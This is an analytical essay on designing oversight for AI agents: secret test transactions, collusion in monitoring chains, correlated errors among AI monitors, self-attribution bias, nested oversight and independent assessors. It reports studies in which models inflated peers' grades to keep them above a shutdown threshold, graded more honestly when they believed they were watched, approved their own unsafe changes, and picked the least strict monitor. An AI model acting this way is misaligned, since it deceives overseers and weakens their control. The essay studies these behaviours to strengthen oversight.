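Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor prove it has looked. In an example from a 2010 version of the paper, a restaurant owner, Ann, pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports that the amounts match. Bob has to count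 the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The same contract could apply to a monitor that reviews agents' transactions. Suppose each check costs the monitor $1, and the operator secretly arranges violations in 2% of transactions. If the operator pays *B* for each one the monitor finds, checking covers its cost only if

0.02 · *B* ≥ 1

so *B* must be at least $50. With tests in only 0.1% of transactions, each find would have to pay $1,000.

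A reward for finds is not enough, though, because the monitor could flag every transaction without looking and collect all the rewards. The operator therefore also has to pay for each correct all-clear, at least 1/0.98, or about $1.02. The table gives the monitor's average profit per transaction, ignoring genuine violations:

| What the monitor does | $50 per find only | $50 per find and $1.02 per correct all-clear |
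|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | $0 | $1.00 |
| Flags everything without looking | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Clears everything without looking | $0 | $1.00 |

The payments in the last column only make honest checking as profitable for the monitor as being lazy, so the operator has to pay slightly more. At $55 and $1.13, honest checking earns $1.21, while the better of the two lazy strategies earns $1.11. The operator could recover much of this by charging the monitor a flat fee per transaction, since a fixed amount doesn't change which choice is best.

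Organisations already use versions of this method, and Rahman gives two examples. In American airport security, covert tests include adding images of bombs to inspectors' screens. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, workers assess some images whose quality is already known. For AI agents, an operator could insert a harmless false transaction between two of its own accounts.

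The tests improve the detection of genuine violations only if the monitor can't tell the two apart. A monitor that recognises tests could check only those carefully. Payment also gives a language model no incentive, so the money has to go to the company that supplies the monitor. Alternatively, the operator can use test results to decide which monitors to retrain or replace.

Rahman admits that collusion can defeat the contract. If a worker tells the monitor which violations the principal ordered, neither has to make any effort. An operator can reduce this risk by putting false transactions directly into the monitor's queue, so that no working agent knows about them. Neither the worker nor the monitor should order the tests, because either could skip them to avoid being tested or to save money.

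Ann has good reason to run honest tests because the money in the till is hers. A marketplace operator oversees transactions on behalf of customers and may earn a fee on every sale, so it might prefer a monitor that finds few violations. The contract ends the regress only if the person at the top is harmed by missed violations.

### What side deals do to the chain

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain in which each monitor can make a secret deal with the one it investigates. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe. The next monitor then investigates whether the accusation was honest.

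Suppose an investigation catches 80% of false accusations, and the first monitor earns $100 for an accusation. The penalty for a false accusation must be at least $125 to deter the monitor from inventing one, because 80% of $125 is $100. But a monitor facing that penalty would pay up to $125 to keep the next monitor quiet. The next monitor's reward must therefore be at least $125, which requires a penalty of about $156. If this pattern continues, the tenth monitor's reward must be at least $745.

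No organisation can keep raising rewards for ever. Strulovici proves that if rewards are capped and investigations sometimes fail, no monitor in an endless chain investigates truthfully in an equilibrium without bribery. The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can strike a deal that benefits both.

Strulovici also objects to Hurwicz's circle, because each guard has indirect control over their own guard. If the first guard can punish the third, and the third can punish the second, the second may hesitate to report the first.

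Oversight can still be useful despite the theorem, since real chains are short and side deals can be difficult to arrange. Strulovici notes that using several monitors at each level may make collusion harder, though they would then have to agree on their findings. But at least one monitor has to be honest for some reason other than rewards and penalties, which is why Strulovici stresses ethical behaviour. For AI overseers, the question is whether training has made them report honestly even when another answer would score better.

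### When two AI monitors miss the same thing

Operators can't hire enough people to review every alert, so many overseers will be AI models. Even an honest model makes mistakes, and a second model catches them only if it doesn't make the same ones.

Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *q* of harmful actions, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Then the share that both miss is

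*q*² + *ρ* · *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is what chance alone would give, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from shared weaknesses. For two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions:

| Correlation, *ρ* | Share that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

In a marketplace with 100 harmful interactions a day, two monitors would together miss one if their errors were independent, and five or six if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

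The 0.39 in the table is a measured value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

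effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *ρ*)

For *k* = 9 judges, the result is about 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were correct 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose judges made independent errors.

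The correlation between two monitors could be higher or lower than 0.39, because Kohli deliberately included questions that divide people and because judging sentences is a different task from monitoring agents. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, also found shared errors. It compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The 60% figure measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so it cannot replace *ρ* in the formula.

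Choosing models from different companies only partly prevents them from making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Newer models have since surpassed the ones these studies tested. If the trend has continued, today's monitors may miss fewer harmful actions, but a larger share of the actions one monitor misses may also be missed by others.

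Adding a weak check to a monitor can catch more harmful actions than adding a second strong model, if the weak check fails for different reasons than the monitor. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding another model that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% undetected. A fixed rule, such as one that blocks any payment to an account less than a day old, might miss 40%. If its misses are independent of the first monitor's, adding it instead leaves 4% undetected.

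Bisconti and colleagues recommend this kind of variety because supervisory models can inherit the biases of the agents they watch. They want different kinds of signal, several ways of observing the same activity, and separate authority for different supervisors. Tomašev and colleagues propose market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation as four layers of defence. They consider the combination robust enough if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

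An operator can measure the correlation with secret tests. Suppose it plants 1,000 known violations and two monitors each miss 100, including 40 that both miss. Then *ρ* = (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.33. The result applies only to violations like those planted, so the tests would not reveal a shared blind spot that nobody has thought of.

### Monitors that favour what they judge

A monitor can also be biased toward models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

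This bias can arise without any loyalty, because a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, with some especially large errors for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong. An operator that uses an older, trusted model to check a newer one should expect both kinds of error.

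Models are more lenient still when they review work they have just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as changes to a program. The model rated the action either in a new conversation or straight after taking it. In a new conversation, models rated a correct change to a program above an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they wrote and rated the change in a single response. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve an unsafe change if they had just written it.

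Longer reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. The bias was much weaker when another model or a person had taken the action, and merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own work. Sending each action to a separate instance in a new conversation is an easy improvement, though that instance would still share the original model's blind spots.

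Models may also protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model against the user's wishes. Some models assigned to grade others inflated the scores of poor performers to keep them above the shutdown threshold, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting other models.

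These experiments were designed to reveal such behaviour, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. They do not establish a motive either. But they are a strong reason not to decide whether a model stays in service solely on the basis of another model's report. Fortune also reports that some graders were more accurate when they thought people were watching, so secret tests of an AI overseer have to look like its everyday work.

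An agent should not choose its own monitor either. In *Do AI models want to be monitored?*, models that could choose among monitors systematically picked the least strict one. Companies that select and pay their own auditors have a similar incentive to choose lenient ones.

### Weaker models that oversee stronger ones

An operator may have no trusted model as capable as the agents it wants to watch. One proposal, which researchers call nested oversight, is to build trust in steps. A weak but trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted checker for the next.

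Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had models play four games in which an overseer tried to detect or contain an opponent, then measured how success varied with both sides' general ability. They expressed ability as an Elo rating, the system that chess uses, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% expected score. The table gives their estimates for nested oversight of a model 400 points stronger than the original overseer:

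| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success fell further when the gap was larger. These success rates are far below what engineers accept in other dangerous technologies, although losing a game is not equivalent to having an accident. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. In the wargame, a third model decided whether the AI system had escaped, and playing a character who escapes is very different from actually escaping.

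The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of overseer. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. An operator could require agents to submit work in an easily checked form, such as a calculation with every step written out, and refuse work that only a stronger model could assess. Engels and colleagues also note that in debate, advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

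Nested oversight is fragile because every step has to succeed. Five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. Adding steps can still help, because each step then has to bridge a smaller gap in ability, so Engels and colleagues calculate the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success. Independent monitors that check the same action involve no such trade-off. If five monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, all five miss only one in 100,000, and each added monitor reduces that share further. Correlated errors take away much of this benefit, so a designer should look for monitors that differ.

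Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning, for example, relies on that reasoning being readable and reflecting what the agent will do.

### Dividing power among overseers

If no single overseer is reliable enough, an organisation can divide the work so that none controls the whole process. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects that the same agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would divide these powers among three branches. One writes the rules for a task, another performs it within those rules, and a third verifies the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step.

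This prevents an agent from rewriting a rule to excuse its own mistake. In the governance graph, for example, the program that imposed fines could not change the published list of penalties. But if the three branches run on copies of one model, they have the same blind spots despite their separate powers. The branches also need a final authority to settle disputes. Ruan assigns this role to a "judicial" organisation governed through a blockchain, so whoever controls that organisation's decisions is the final overseer. Ruan works for the foundation behind the design, which has its own digital token. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical financial settlement rather than results from a running system.

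Mutual monitoring avoids the need for a final authority by having agents check one another. It is quick and takes few resources, but it is the method most prone to shared errors, leniency towards peers and side deals. It works better between agents with opposing interests than between agents that both benefit from hiding a loss from their principals. For example, a buyer's agent has a strong incentive to report that a supplier delivered 400 units instead of 500, and the supplier's agent has a strong incentive to dispute a false report.

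A human board can be independent of the models, but it could not review a million transactions a day, so it should oversee the monitor. Suppose the board plants 500 violations each month and the monitor usually misses 25, give or take about five by chance. If the monitor misses 50 one month, the board knows that something has changed and can investigate. A few people can do this if they control the tests, have their own budget and can suspend the monitor without asking the team that runs it.

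A board can still fail if its members depend on the company for their jobs or hear only what the company's managers choose to tell them. Board members therefore need to answer to someone who suffers when oversight fails, such as customers or an elected government. This is Hurwicz's solution, and it works only if those people can see enough evidence to know when to act.

### Outside assessors and their independence

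In late 2026, two leading AI companies gave outsiders more access to that evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement with METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with four organisations that study AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
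| Assessors | Six members of METR's staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto their reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

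Broad access matters because an assessor who sees only selected documents can't tell what is missing. An agreed scope is easier for a company to accept, but it can leave out the area where a fault lies. The right to publish matters just as much, because a company can easily ignore findings that only it sees. Redactions are sometimes necessary to protect security or personal data, but they can also hide embarrassing details. One safeguard would be to publish the number of redactions and the reason for each, and let a second outsider compare the original with the public version.

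Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner's authority comes from the law, so a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the result. METR, by contrast, works inside Anthropic under an agreement between the two. From 2028, however, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

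METR also appears in both columns of the table, so it can compare the two companies' practices as far as confidentiality allows. But any blind spot in its methods would affect both. OpenAI's four assessors reduce this risk if they examine overlapping questions with different methods. If each has a separate scope, they may miss one another's mistakes.

Assessors inside an AI company can examine its models and how it tests and monitors them, but they may not be able to examine how its customers later connect agents to other firms' agents. To assess a whole population of agents, the assessors would need evidence from marketplaces and customers.

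Outside assessors also rely on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

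The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information even from an assessor it trusts. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less, whichever account is right. A company could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a list of what staff may share and giving them a protected channel to the assessor. It could also agree to inform the assessor's board before disciplining anyone over contact with the assessor, so that someone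 outside the company could review the case.

### Who can oversee in each tier

An organisation has the most power over its overseers under singular governance, where it also has the least reason to doubt them. It can plant tests anywhere, compare monitors on the same cases and replace any that perform badly. But the teams that run and monitor the agents often answer to the same executive, who may want a product to launch on time. The monitoring team should therefore report to the board, which can bring in an outside assessor for systems that could harm people beyond the organisation.

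Under federated governance, the marketplace operator is the natural overseer of its members, because it sees traffic that no member can see alone. Members then have to oversee the operator. They could elect an audit committee that uses the enforcement log to compare how the operator treats large and small sellers. The committee could also send in test buyers without telling the operator which purchases are tests. Large sellers should not control the committee's votes, since they benefit most from lenient enforcement.

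Open environments have no operator to audit and no members to elect a committee. Oversight there comes from several parties, such as card issuers, registries, independent researchers and courts, each of which sees only a small part of what happens. Reid and colleagues find some risks that no existing actor is responsible for. Anyone can still make a test purchase from an agent that sells to the public and publish the result, and a card issuer can refuse payments to sellers that fail. But neither the tester nor the card issuer can force a stranger's agent to keep logs or admit an assessor. A principal who sends an agent into such an environment therefore has to rely mainly on limits that work without an overseer, such as a card with $300 on it.
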